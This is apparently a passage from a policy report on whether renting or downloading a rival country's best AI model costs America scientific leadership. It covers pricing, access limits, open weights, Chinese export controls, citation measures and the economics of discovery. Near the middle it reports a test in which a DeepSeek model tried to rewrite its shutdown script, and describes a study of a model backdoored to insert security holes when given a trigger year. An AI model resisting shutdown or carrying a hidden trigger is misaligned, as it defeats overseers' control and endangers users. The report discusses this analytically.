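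The owner's government could increase the share by giving the country's universities early access. If this raised the pace from 20 problems a month to 60, scientists in the owner's country would solve 180 of the 200 before any foreigner could start. This is the most worrying case for the United States, because a whole country would have the head start instead of one company with a few good mathematicians.

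This advantage has limits. A head start matters little for long projects, so the table applies mainly to mathematics, computing and other work that needs no laboratory. The owner also gains little by withholding a model for longer than its lead, because by then rival models can solve the same problems. In the example, where the owner solves 20 problems a month, a three-month lead would let it solve at most 60 before rivals could, and a lead of seven and a half months at most 150. A country can therefore limit the harm by staying close behind, even if it never regains the lead.

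The example also treats all problems as equally important. An owner would probably start with the most important ones, so its first 60 might matter more than the other 140. But the owner has to guess which problems its model can solve, and it can miss some, as OpenAI did with the spanning-tree algorithm.

### Raising prices

Companies charge for models by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A project in which agents read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million would cost $2,000 for reading and $1,000 for writing. The total of $3,000 is what Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agents for six days of research.

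If the owner charged foreigners ten times as much, the project would cost $30,000. A drug company running a clinical trial could easily afford that, but a doctoral student couldn't. Using 10,000 agents to attempt a famous problem would cost tens of millions of dollars instead of millions. The owner pays only the cost of running its computers, so charging others a high price would leave the most ambitious projects to the owner.

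Competition limits this power too. Customers will pay extra only for what the best model does better than the second best, and that difference is small while several companies are within a few months of one another. So far, competition has tended to push prices down. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept the base price the same and took 75% off the charge for text the model has already processed.

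A shortage of computing capacity may be a bigger obstacle than a high price. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users of Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked capacity. China has perhaps a ninth of America's computing capacity. If a Chinese company owned the best model, it might be unable to serve every American scientist who wanted to rent it, and it would have good reason to serve Chinese customers first.

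### Limiting what the model will do

An owner can let foreigners use a model but stop it from helping with certain subjects. Anthropic already sells its best models at two levels of access. Anyone can rent Fable, while Axios describes Mythos as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad *classifier* for biology, a program that checks requests and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Biologists with ordinary accounts had to work within its limits. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to let more harmless work through. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the alternative to launching with these limits was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

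These limits were public and were meant to prevent biological weapons. An owner that wanted to hold back a rival country's science could secretly use the same method to give that country's customers slightly worse answers. Scientists notice a refusal straight away, but they might mistake a poor answer for the model's best. To catch this, a laboratory could keep a private set of problems with known answers and run them regularly through accounts that don't reveal who is asking. It would then see a sudden drop in quality, but a model that had been weaker for foreigners from the start would be harder to detect.

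### Reading what users ask

The owner's contracts and its country's laws determine how much of its customers' input it can keep. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data to study attempts to get around the safeguards. It admitted that this had "real costs" with customers. In September it offered businesses new safeguards that it says protect them as much as keeping no data would.

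Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI showed how hard it is for one scientist to find out what happened to a draft. A government that could read thousands of laboratories' requests to a model would see which problems a country's scientists thought promising and which approaches had failed. Scientists seldom publish their failures. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, so American scientists couldn't safely rely on a Chinese company's promise of privacy. They could keep their best ideas out of the model, but it would then be less useful to them.

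### What a download changes

Scientists who run an open-weight model on their own computers depend on its owner far less:

| Owner's power | After scientists download the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusing access | Gone for this version, though the owner can keep the next one to itself |
| Releasing late | Unchanged, because the owner still chooses when to publish the weights |
| Raising prices | Gone, apart from any licence fee; users pay for their own computers |
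| Limiting the model | The owner's filters are gone, but habits from training remain unless users retrain the model |
| Reading queries | Gone |

Many American companies already use Chinese models in this way, as Lohn noted. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

Very large models are less convenient to download and run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is more than the combined chip memory of a standard server with eight Nvidia H200s. Few university departments own enough equipment to run the model for many people. But an American cloud company can download the weights and rent the model to scientists, and the Chinese owner then cannot see their questions or cut them off.

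DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence for most of its open models, while Moonshot requires businesses and other large-scale users of Kimi K3 to buy a commercial licence. Moonshot could refuse to sell one to an American cloud company, although it might have trouble enforcing the refusal in an American court.

A user who downloads a model also gets its faults. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of test cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports the test and notes that such filters don't come with the weights. Faults may also be deliberate. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove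 this behaviour. Nobody can yet inspect a large set of weights and rule out something similar, so a careful laboratory would check a Chinese model's code and conclusions before relying on them. Checking is easy for a proof that a computer can verify, but much harder for a judgement about which experiment to run.

Some Americans would rather ban these models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that their spread abroad has raised concerns in Washington about China's progress. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, including American ones, for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and admitting only those that pass. If the United States banned Chinese open-weight models, its own government would be cutting off American scientists.

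When a model's weights are public, a country with more compute can get more out of the model than the country that made it. If the United States had nine times China's compute, and both countries used the same share of their chips to run the same Chinese model, the United States could run nine copies for every one in China. If China used three times as large a share, the United States could still run three times as many copies. This advantage matters most for work that scientists can split into many separate attempts, such as searching for drug candidates. It doesn't help with problems that only a newer, unreleased model can solve. American companies also use most of their chips for paying customers, so scientists would benefit only if someone paid for their computing time.

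### Could China close its models?

Supporters of the rental argument can reply that openness is a policy that Beijing or the companies can change. Chinese companies have had reasons to publish their weights while they were behind, since doing so wins them users abroad and lets those users run the models on their own computers when the company is short of them. A company with the best model in the world could charge for it instead. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that government support had contributed substantially to the growth of China's open models and warned that this support might not continue.

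*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes meetings in which China's commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some not yet released. The limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which companies could release basic models after a simple filing but would have to keep the most sensitive ones secret or within China.

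Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with those who took the speech to mean that China had settled the matter. He notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that China has long insisted on both development and security without saying which comes first.

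On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists three thresholds for large models, taken from an account linked to Chinese state television: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026).

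The draft would restrict renting less than downloading. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* explains that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and paid remote services. But the government could restrict a large model that runs on a foreign customer's own machines. A Chinese company that ran the same model in its own data centre abroad could face looser restrictions. If officials enforced these rules strictly, foreign users would have to switch from downloaded models to rented ones, over which the owner has all five powers.

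So far the government seems in no hurry to do this. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, that open-source exports may qualify for automatic licences, and that the rules won't apply to technology that is already public. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission to release models openly and license them abroad. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still letting models out but is making clear that it could stop them.

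Some companies are also becoming more cautious. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open and closed models in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one can be released under the usual procedures. One that equals or beats the best open model needs extra tests without filters and approval from an ethics committee. If it matches the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will release the weights only after showing that the model stays safely below its danger limits.

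These rules are strictest in the situation the rental argument describes. A Chinese model better than every American one would probably fall into the top tier, so DeepSeek might offer it to foreigners only as a rented service. The policy is voluntary, relies on expert judgement and covers one company.

In December, MiniMax announced M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model that it says has broken modern encryption schemes nobody had publicly broken before. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company removed some abilities from the public version and will provide them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. MiniMax gives security as its reason, much as Anthropic does for Mythos. But the arrangement lets some Chinese researchers use abilities that American researchers can't, in a field where breaking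 a scheme is itself a scientific result.

No one can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If China closed its models, American scientists could keep using and improving the last open version, or use an American model if it were better. With American labs only a few months behind, their models would soon be better than that version. American scientists would then lose little from the closure itself, and their main disadvantage would be China's remaining lead.

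## What has decided scientific leadership so far?

Research money, trained people, migration and industry explain most of the recent shift in scientific leadership, and AI models have not yet had a visible effect on it. China overtook the United States on several counts of influential papers between 2017 and 2023 and has pulled further ahead since then, even though American companies have had the best models. The United States still leads on some measures of quality. This history counts against premise 5, that models now matter more than people, money and laboratories, but for most of that period AI could do little research by itself.

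### How to measure leadership

Nobody keeps a list of the world's most important discoveries, so analysts use substitutes. The most common is the *highly cited paper*, one that ranks in the top 10% or 1% of its field and year by citations from later papers.

| Measure | United States | China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-science papers in the top 10% by citations, yearly average for 2022–2024 | 29,911 | 84,392 | Who is citing the papers, and which few matter most |
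| Share of the country's own papers in the top 1%, 2022 | 1.7% | 1.3% | How many papers the country publishes |
| Growth in output in leading journals, 2024–2025 | 4.2% | 22.4% | Research published elsewhere, data and software |
| Places on a list of highly cited researchers, 2026 | 2,606 | 1,484 | Younger scientists, and where people trained |
| Share of team leaders in joint US–China research, 2023 | 55% | 45% | Everything each country does without the other |

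China is far ahead on the first measure, which comes from a Japanese government institute and appears in *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers*. China's papers were 40.6% of the world total and America's 14.4%, according to Ifeng's *日本发布排名* (2026). Cankao Xiaoxi's *日本发布排名* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei report, says China passed the United States in total papers in 2017, in the top 10% of most-cited papers in 2018 and in the top 1% in 2019.

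These counts favour countries that publish a lot. The second measure corrects for this by using the share of each country's papers that reach the top 1%. American papers do better on this measure, according to *Discovery* (2026) from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science. Their advantage was largest in health sciences, where 1.86% of American papers and 1.06% of Chinese ones reached the top 1%. The two countries were almost level in chemistry. But China published about twice as many papers in 2022, so it still had more in the top 1% overall, roughly 11,600 to 7,600.

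Chinese scientists also cite one another heavily. In NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao studied 44 million publications and found that 58 to 68% of citations to Chinese papers came from other Chinese papers. China produces about a third of the world's papers, so that share would be about a third if scientists paid no attention to nationality. Some of the excess is natural, because people cite colleagues who work on the same problems in the same language. Still, citation counts probably overstate how much the rest of the world relies on Chinese work.

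The Nature Index (2026) counts papers in 178 respected publications rather than counting citations. Countries split the credit for each paper, so one with four authors, one of them in the United States, adds a quarter of a paper to the American total. In the latest tables, for 2025, nine of the top ten institutions are Chinese, and the other, Harvard, is third. The United States leads in health and social sciences. The index counts a routine paper as much as a revolutionary one, and its publishers warn against judging institutions by it alone.

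The United States does better when analysts count people. On 18 November the data company Clarivate published its yearly list of highly cited researchers, which excludes those with suspicious publishing or citation patterns. *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单* (Wang and Wan, 2026) reports that American institutions had 37% of the places and mainland Chinese institutions 21%. Clarivate's *2026 Research Fronts Report* (2026), which covers especially active research topics, also ranks the United States first in all 11 broad fields, with China second and catching up.

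Prizes come closest to rewarding important discoveries, but they come late. Tu Youyou won a Nobel Prize in 2015 for work on malaria that she did in China in the early 1970s. It can also be hard to credit a prize to one country. Hong Wang and Yu Deng, who won Fields Medals in mathematics in 2026, began their education in China and took their doctorates in the United States.

### Who leads joint research teams?

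Scientific leadership also depends on who directs the work. Wu, Esposito and Evans tried to measure this for international teams in *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024). PNAS published a revised version in October 2025 as *Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership*.

The researchers started with 83,877 papers from journals that print what each author did. They treated people who conceived, designed or supervised a project as leaders, and people who collected data or ran experiments as supporters. They trained a machine-learning model to predict an author's role from nine facts, including the length of the author's career, past citations and the rank of the author's institution. They then applied the model to almost six million papers, each by authors from exactly two of 13 countries or regions.

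The share of leaders in US–China teams who worked in China rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. The number of Chinese leaders rose from 4,429 in 2010–2012 to 12,714 by 2023, according to Physics World's *Scientific collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists*. If the trend continues, China will have an equal share of leaders in chemistry, materials science and computer science by 2028, and in mathematics, physics and engineering by 2031. The 2024 version of the analysis put the date at 2026 for all of these fields, so the dates are very sensitive to the data and method.

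A second measure in the 2024 version, the *lead premium*, is much less favourable to China. It is a country's share of the leaders minus its share of the supporters. If China supplied 45% of the leaders and 60% of the supporters, its premium would be minus 15 percentage points. Wu and colleagues expected China to match the United States on this measure only after 2087, and never in high-impact journals. China's best scientists increasingly run joint projects, but most Chinese participants still have supporting roles. The measure puts any country with a very large scientific workforce at a disadvantage, since most of its scientists can't be leaders.

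In tests, about three in ten of the people the model labelled as leaders were not leaders. The model also relies partly on seniority and citations, so it may have labelled more Chinese scientists as leaders because they had become older and better known. Joint papers are also a small part of Chinese science, as only 16% of Chinese articles in 2024 had a foreign co-author, according to NCSES.

### China gained while America had the best models

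American companies have had the best models since 2023, when China took first place in the Nature Index. China scored 32,122 in 2024 and the United States 22,083, according to a Nature article that UkrINTEI reposted. In 2025, China's output grew about five times as fast as America's. China was therefore able to overtake the United States and keep gaining ground without having the best models.

This doesn't prove that models make no difference. China passed the United States in highly cited papers before ChatGPT existed, so AI chatbots can't have affected that change. Even after 2023, most scientists who used AI used old, small models, and Chinese scientists used them heavily. America might have lost more ground without its AI companies. The measures in the table are also all too slow to reflect the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

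The history does show that other causes are strong enough to move scientific leadership from one country to another within about twenty years.

### Money and trained people

In 1960 the United States paid for 69% of the world's research and development (R&D), according to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026). By 2000 its share was 39%, and China's was 5%. In 2024 China narrowly overtook the United States, spending $1.028 trillion to America's $1.009 trillion, adjusted for price differences. America still spends a larger share of its national income on R&D, 3.4% compared with China's 2.7%.

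China's R&D spending is also growing faster, rising by 13.1% in 2024 while America's rose by 6.7%. If both countries kept up those rates for five more years, China would be spending about 36% more than the United States. Both countries spend much of this money on developing products, including about two-thirds of it in the United States, so not all of it leads to scientific discoveries.

Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind, depends more on governments. The federal government pays for 40% of US basic research, and universities carry out almost half of it. A country can therefore have the world's richest technology companies and still weaken its science by cutting public grants.

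China has also trained more scientists. Its universities awarded 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, and American universities awarded 45,000 in 2023, according to NCSES's *Executive Summary*. Nagaraj and Yao attribute China's rise to both more researchers and more output per researcher. In their data for 2022, Chinese scientists were 18% of all researchers but 26% of those publishing in top journals.

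### Where scientists choose to work

American universities and laboratories rely heavily on people from abroad. In 2023, 46% of US science and engineering workers with doctorates were born in other countries. Students on temporary visas earned 61% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. About three-quarters of those who earn science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas are still in the country five years later, and about two-thirds after ten.

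The United States still has a very large advantage in attracting AI researchers. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had moved the other way. The ratio appears to count everyone who had moved by 2025, including many years earlier, rather than only those who moved that year. It does not cover Chinese researchers who never left.

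Researchers who stayed in China matter a great deal. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 40.6% of the elite AI researchers tracked by the Carnegie Endowment's China centre worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. This was mainly because more Chinese researchers chose to work at home. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that a study by Stanford and its Hoover Institution found China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad.

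Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to a New York Times article that Low (2025) quotes. The United States is keeping most of the people it attracted earlier, but it can't count on attracting the next generation.

Recent American policy makes it harder for the United States to attract and keep scientists. The Trump administration has pushed for large cuts to research budgets, used federal funding to pressure universities, and sharply raised the cost of H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, told CNN that Chinese universities see these changes as "a gift from Trump" that will help them recruit. Semafor's *China increasingly leads US in global research* (2025) reports that scientists, especially those of Chinese descent, are leaving the United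 States.

Some effects already appear in official figures. The number of foreign students taking science and engineering degrees in the United States fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, and the number taking master's degrees fell by 24%. Research spending inside civilian federal facilities fell by 14% in the 2025 financial year, while research spending inside defence facilities rose by 16%, according to NCSES's *R&D Performance within Department of Defense Facilities Increased 16%* (2026). The civilian fall of about $2 billion doesn't include grants to universities, and it will take years to affect the number of highly cited papers.

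China offers foreign researchers special visas and grants but still struggles to attract them, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports.

### Laboratories and industry

Each country tends to lead in the sciences that its industries use. American companies spend 17% of their R&D money on pharmaceuticals, while Chinese companies spend 4%, and 57% of American university research is in the life sciences. The United States leads in medicine on almost every measure. China has the world's largest high-technology manufacturing sector, and its companies spend more than any other country's on research into computers, electronics and optical products. According to Nagaraj and Yao, China produces over 60% of breakthrough papers in materials engineering, communications engineering and physical chemistry.

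This pattern is hard to explain with AI models. A general-purpose model helps both chemists and doctors, so a lead in AI would not by itself put one country ahead in medicine and the other in materials. Factories and hospitals can explain it, since they supply researchers with problems, equipment, data and jobs. Research probably also shapes industry, because strong university chemistry helps to create a chemical industry.

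American policy may have increased Chinese research. Chinese companies increased their R&D spending by 13% in 2024 and overtook American companies, with especially strong growth in electronics. Observers cited in the Nikkei report attribute this partly to American export controls on chips, which gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own.

### The collider America did not build

American particle physicists already depend on an instrument abroad. In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas with a planned 87-kilometre ring, after the country had spent about $2 billion on it. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, went on to build the Large Hadron Collider, which has a 27-kilometre ring and was designed for about a third of the Texas machine's energy. In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million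 in money and equipment to the project, and many American physicists moved their research there.

American physicists kept a large role in particle physics even though the Large Hadron Collider was built in Europe. More than 1,700 people from American institutions worked on the collider and its experiments. They made up about a third of CMS, one of the two teams that announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, and an American, Joseph Incandela, led CMS at the time. American members of the teams got the data at the same time as their European colleagues and signed the same papers. The Nobel Prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists, Peter Higgs in Scotland and François Englert in Belgium, who had proposed the underlying idea in 1964.

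Europe got the collider itself, much of the construction work and the experience of running it, and most of the power to decide what to build next. CERN's member states choose its next big project, and the United States is only an observer. In 2011 Fermilab, near Chicago, shut down the Tevatron, America's last collider at the highest energies. Young American physicists who want to work at those energies now have to join a project based abroad.

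The case suggests that scientists can remain leaders while using someone else's instrument, but CERN was a much better host than a Chinese AI company might be. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and forbids military work, while a company can use its best model in secret. CERN also needed the Americans, who designed and built parts of the collider and its detectors, whereas someone who rents a model contributes only money. And a frontier model could affect almost every science at once, while a collider serves one branch of physics.

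In 2024, even CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and several hundred scientists lost their access. A Chinese company under orders from its government could cut off Americans much faster.

In one respect, though, depending on another country's collider is worse than depending on its AI models, because a collider can't be downloaded and building a replacement takes decades and billions of dollars. The United States still has no equivalent more than thirty years after the cancellation. If it lost its lead in AI but kept its advantage in compute, it could probably build a model as good as the one it had been renting within months.

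### What if AI does the research itself?

Supporters of premise 5 can reply that all of this evidence comes from a time when only people could do research. A country that wanted more research had to train or attract more scientists. If AI can do the work itself, a country can get more researchers by running more copies of a model.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that China has two million scientists and the United States has one million. If AI adds the work of 100,000 scientists to the United States alone, China is still far ahead. If it adds the work of ten million, the United States has more than five times China's research capacity, and the number of doctorates each country awards hardly matters. A forecast based on the trend of the past twenty years would miss this change.

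Lin and Stewart say the aim of the Genesis Mission is "exponentially increasing discoveries per scientist". Under its plan, AI would run experiments lasting several days without human help in 2027, and whole research facilities would improve their own methods by 2028. Officials told Lin and Stewart's workshop that AI agents had already helped to cut the production time for prototype flight vehicles from years to months. These are the programme's own targets and examples, but in the future they describe, migration and university budgets would matter much less to scientific leadership.

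The reply depends on having enough compute to run the model. China has far less compute than the United States, so owning the best model would give it scientific leadership only if the model's quality made up for running fewer copies.

Cheap artificial scientists would also raise the value of the other resources that research requires. If AI could propose a thousand promising drugs a week, the country with the most laboratories, hospitals and willing patients could test the most. Lin and Stewart themselves see the national laboratories' decades of experimental data as an American advantage that no other country can match, although most of it is too poorly documented for AI to use. Mathematics needs almost none of these resources, so premise 5 is likely to come true there first, if it does anywhere.

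## What does a country lose when discoveries are made elsewhere?

A country loses little when foreign scientists publish a discovery, provided it has people who can understand and use it. It loses more when foreigners patent the discovery, and most when they keep it secret. Premise 6, that losing scientific leadership does grave harm, is therefore strong for code-breaking, weapons and methods of building better AI, but much weaker for most published science.

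### Vannevar Bush's warning

Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research office, warned in 1945 that a nation that depends on others for basic scientific knowledge will be "slow in its industrial progress" and weak in world trade, however skilled its mechanics are. He described basic research as "scientific capital", the fund of knowledge behind new products. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked him how the government could support science in peacetime, and his report, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation [NSF], 2023), led Congress to create NSF in 1950.

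Bush admitted that American mechanics in the nineteenth century had built largely on the discoveries of European scientists, and that the country had prospered this way. He thought this could not continue, because the war had ravaged Europe and future technology would depend on basic science more than ever.

With Europe in ruins, Bush feared that the discoveries America needed would not exist unless Americans made them. The rental argument involves no such shortage. If China took the lead in science by making more discoveries, Americans could use the ones it published. Basic science is still growing in importance, as it was in 1945, but this shows only that a country needs the knowledge, not that it has to produce it. Bush praised the success of penicillin, which went from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the usual time, although Alexander Fleming had discovered it in London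 and a team at Oxford had turned it into a medicine.

In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes points out that Bush's warning rests on an unstated assumption that a nation recaptures the technological benefit of its own basic science. Economists have since found reasons to doubt this.

### Who gets the benefit?

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, based his theory of growth on the difference between ideas and objects. Only one factory can use a particular machine at a time, but every factory can use the same formula at once. If an American company applies a Chinese discovery, China can still use it too.

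William Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, studied how much of the value of new technology went to the companies that introduced it in the American economy from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that producers captured only a tiny fraction and that most of the benefit went to consumers. An earlier version of the paper put the producers' share at about 2.2%, based on an estimate that innovators started with about 7% of the gains and lost roughly a fifth of their share each year.

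Suppose a Chinese company makes a discovery worth $100 billion to the world and keeps $2.2 billion as profit. Suppose also that the other $97.8 billion goes to users in every country, in proportion to the size of each economy. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so Americans would get about $24 billion. China has about a sixth, so it would get about $16 billion as a user and $18.5 billion in total, which is less than the United States would gain.

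America's real share would probably be smaller. Nordhaus counted extra profits but left out the wages, training and supplier businesses that come with a new industry, most of which stay where the industry is. His figure is also an average for a whole economy, and a company with a strong patent or a well-kept secret can keep much more.

A foreign discovery can even make a country poorer through trade. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 2004 how this could happen if China became much better at making something that America exports. If the product were aircraft, American airlines would pay less for planes, but American manufacturers would have to sell theirs abroad for less, and the country could lose more as a seller than it gained as a buyer. This is the best modern version of Bush's point about trade. It applies to industries in which the United States is a large exporter. A Chinese discovery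 that made America's imports cheaper would make America richer.

### Ding's theory of technology and power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that countries become powerful by inventing technologies first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power and electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. Ding argues that the greatest gains go to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, wherever it was invented. He contrasts this with the common view that countries rise by dominating innovation in a few leading industries.

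The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024), a review of Ding's book, finds the historical cases most persuasive. In Britain's industrial revolution, productivity and industrial output did not begin to rise sharply until decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. Ding attributes the rise to the gradual spread of machinery and factories and to Britain's many trained mechanics and engineers.

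American industry's rise between 1870 and 1914 is the hardest case to reconcile with Bush's argument. Europe still led in science, and Germany had brilliant chemists and a powerful chemical industry. But the United States spread machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes through many industries, and it overtook both Britain and Germany.

In the 1980s, Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States as the leading economy, but it never did. Ding's explanation is that American companies used computers in far more of the economy, because the country had many more software engineers and computer scientists.

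If Ding is right, China could make most of the world's discoveries and still not overtake America economically, provided America is good at using them. He thinks this depends mainly on broad technical education. He also thinks American policymakers worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and he criticises them for turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

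*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews that raise several objections to Ding's book, along with his reply. Daniel Drezner says Ding's theory explains the past but gives little guidance about the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics, including the groups that lose from a new technology and may resist it.

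Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think Ding needs to say in advance which institutions spread technology well, instead of inferring it from the countries where technology spread. Ding concedes he doesn't specify this precisely. They also ask whether relying on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks, a concern similar to the worry about renting a Chinese model. They wonder whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If so, a new technology might change the balance of power in years instead of decades, and a country that started late would have less time to catch up.

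David Kang's simpler explanation of the Japanese case is that Japan had too few people. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of America's output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He adds that China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, while Japan's reached 71%.

Kang's objection shows how little a handful of cases can prove. The United States of 1900 also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and oil, and no one can test whether it would have risen without them. Ding himself said on a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE that he wasn't offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise, only of how technology contributed if it was the driving force. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says he focuses on economic power because a country can convert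 it into military strength. That conversion takes time, so his theory does little to address fears of a sudden military surprise.

It is also unclear which country is better at spreading AI. Ding expects America to do better, but Klaassen and McDonald (2026) draw on his theory in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* and conclude that China may be years ahead. They point out that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. But CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a November 2025 Microsoft estimate that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China still had 2.6 times as many users because its population is much larger.

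China's plan to put AI everywhere could bring huge growth but also speed up social unrest, Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. If the plan succeeds and China also leads in discovery, the United States could no longer rely on being better at using other people's ideas. But a faster American frontier lab would do little for a factory or hospital that hasn't adopted the models already on sale.

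### Why a country still needs its own scientists

Anyone may read a published discovery, but few people can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the company already knows, and companies that do their own research make better use of other people's.

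Economists usually expect companies to do less research when rivals can copy the results. But Cohen and Levinthal noticed that a company also has a reason to do more research when its rivals are making useful discoveries, because otherwise it won't be able to learn from those discoveries. They compared companies' research spending as a share of sales with survey answers about conditions in their industries, and the results broadly fitted the theory, according to AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, a summary of their paper.

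Something similar seems to be true of countries. Griffith, Redding and van Reenen studied industries in twelve mostly rich OECD countries in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (2004). Research spending helped industries catch up with the leaders as well as innovate, and education and skills also mattered a great deal. Trade had only a small effect, which suggests a country can't learn what foreigners know just by buying their products.

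This argument supports keeping American science strong, but it does little to show that American science must come first. A country with a trillion-dollar research budget could fall to second place in discoveries and still have experts in every field who could follow the leader's work. It would be in more trouble if it stopped training those experts on the grounds that China was making the discoveries.

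Countries may come to need good AI models to absorb discoveries made elsewhere. Michael Rubinstein was able to study the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days because he could use American models in Canada. If only a very good model can explain a future discovery, scientists without one will take longer to understand it, even if it is public.

The cost of this delay depends on how fast knowledge is growing. Take the worst case, in which all new knowledge comes from abroad and a country always puts it to use T years late. If useful knowledge grows by a fraction g each year, the country has 1 − (1+g)^−T less of it than the leader:

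| Yearly growth of useful knowledge | 3 months late | 1 year late | 5 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% less | 2% less | 9% less |
| 10% | 2% less | 9% less | 38% less |
| 30% | 6% less | 23% less | 73% less |

If useful knowledge grows by 2% a year, roughly the pace at which rich economies have grown, being a year late hardly matters. At 30%, a country five years behind would have only about a quarter as much as the leader. People who expect AI to speed up science enormously therefore have more reason to accept premise 6 than people who expect modest gains. The table also shows the value of absorbing discoveries quickly. At 30% growth, cutting the delay from five years to one would give a country almost three times as much useful knowledge, even if it made no discoveries of its own.

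### Knowledge that does not spread

Bush treated military research differently from the rest of science. He wrote that the battle against German submarines was a contest of scientific techniques, and that the Allies' margin of success was "dangerously small". Radar gave the Allies a new way to detect the enemy, but countermeasures soon appeared that could often block it. Three new devices finally defeated the V-1 flying bomb, but the Allies could stop the V-2 rocket only by capturing its launching sites.

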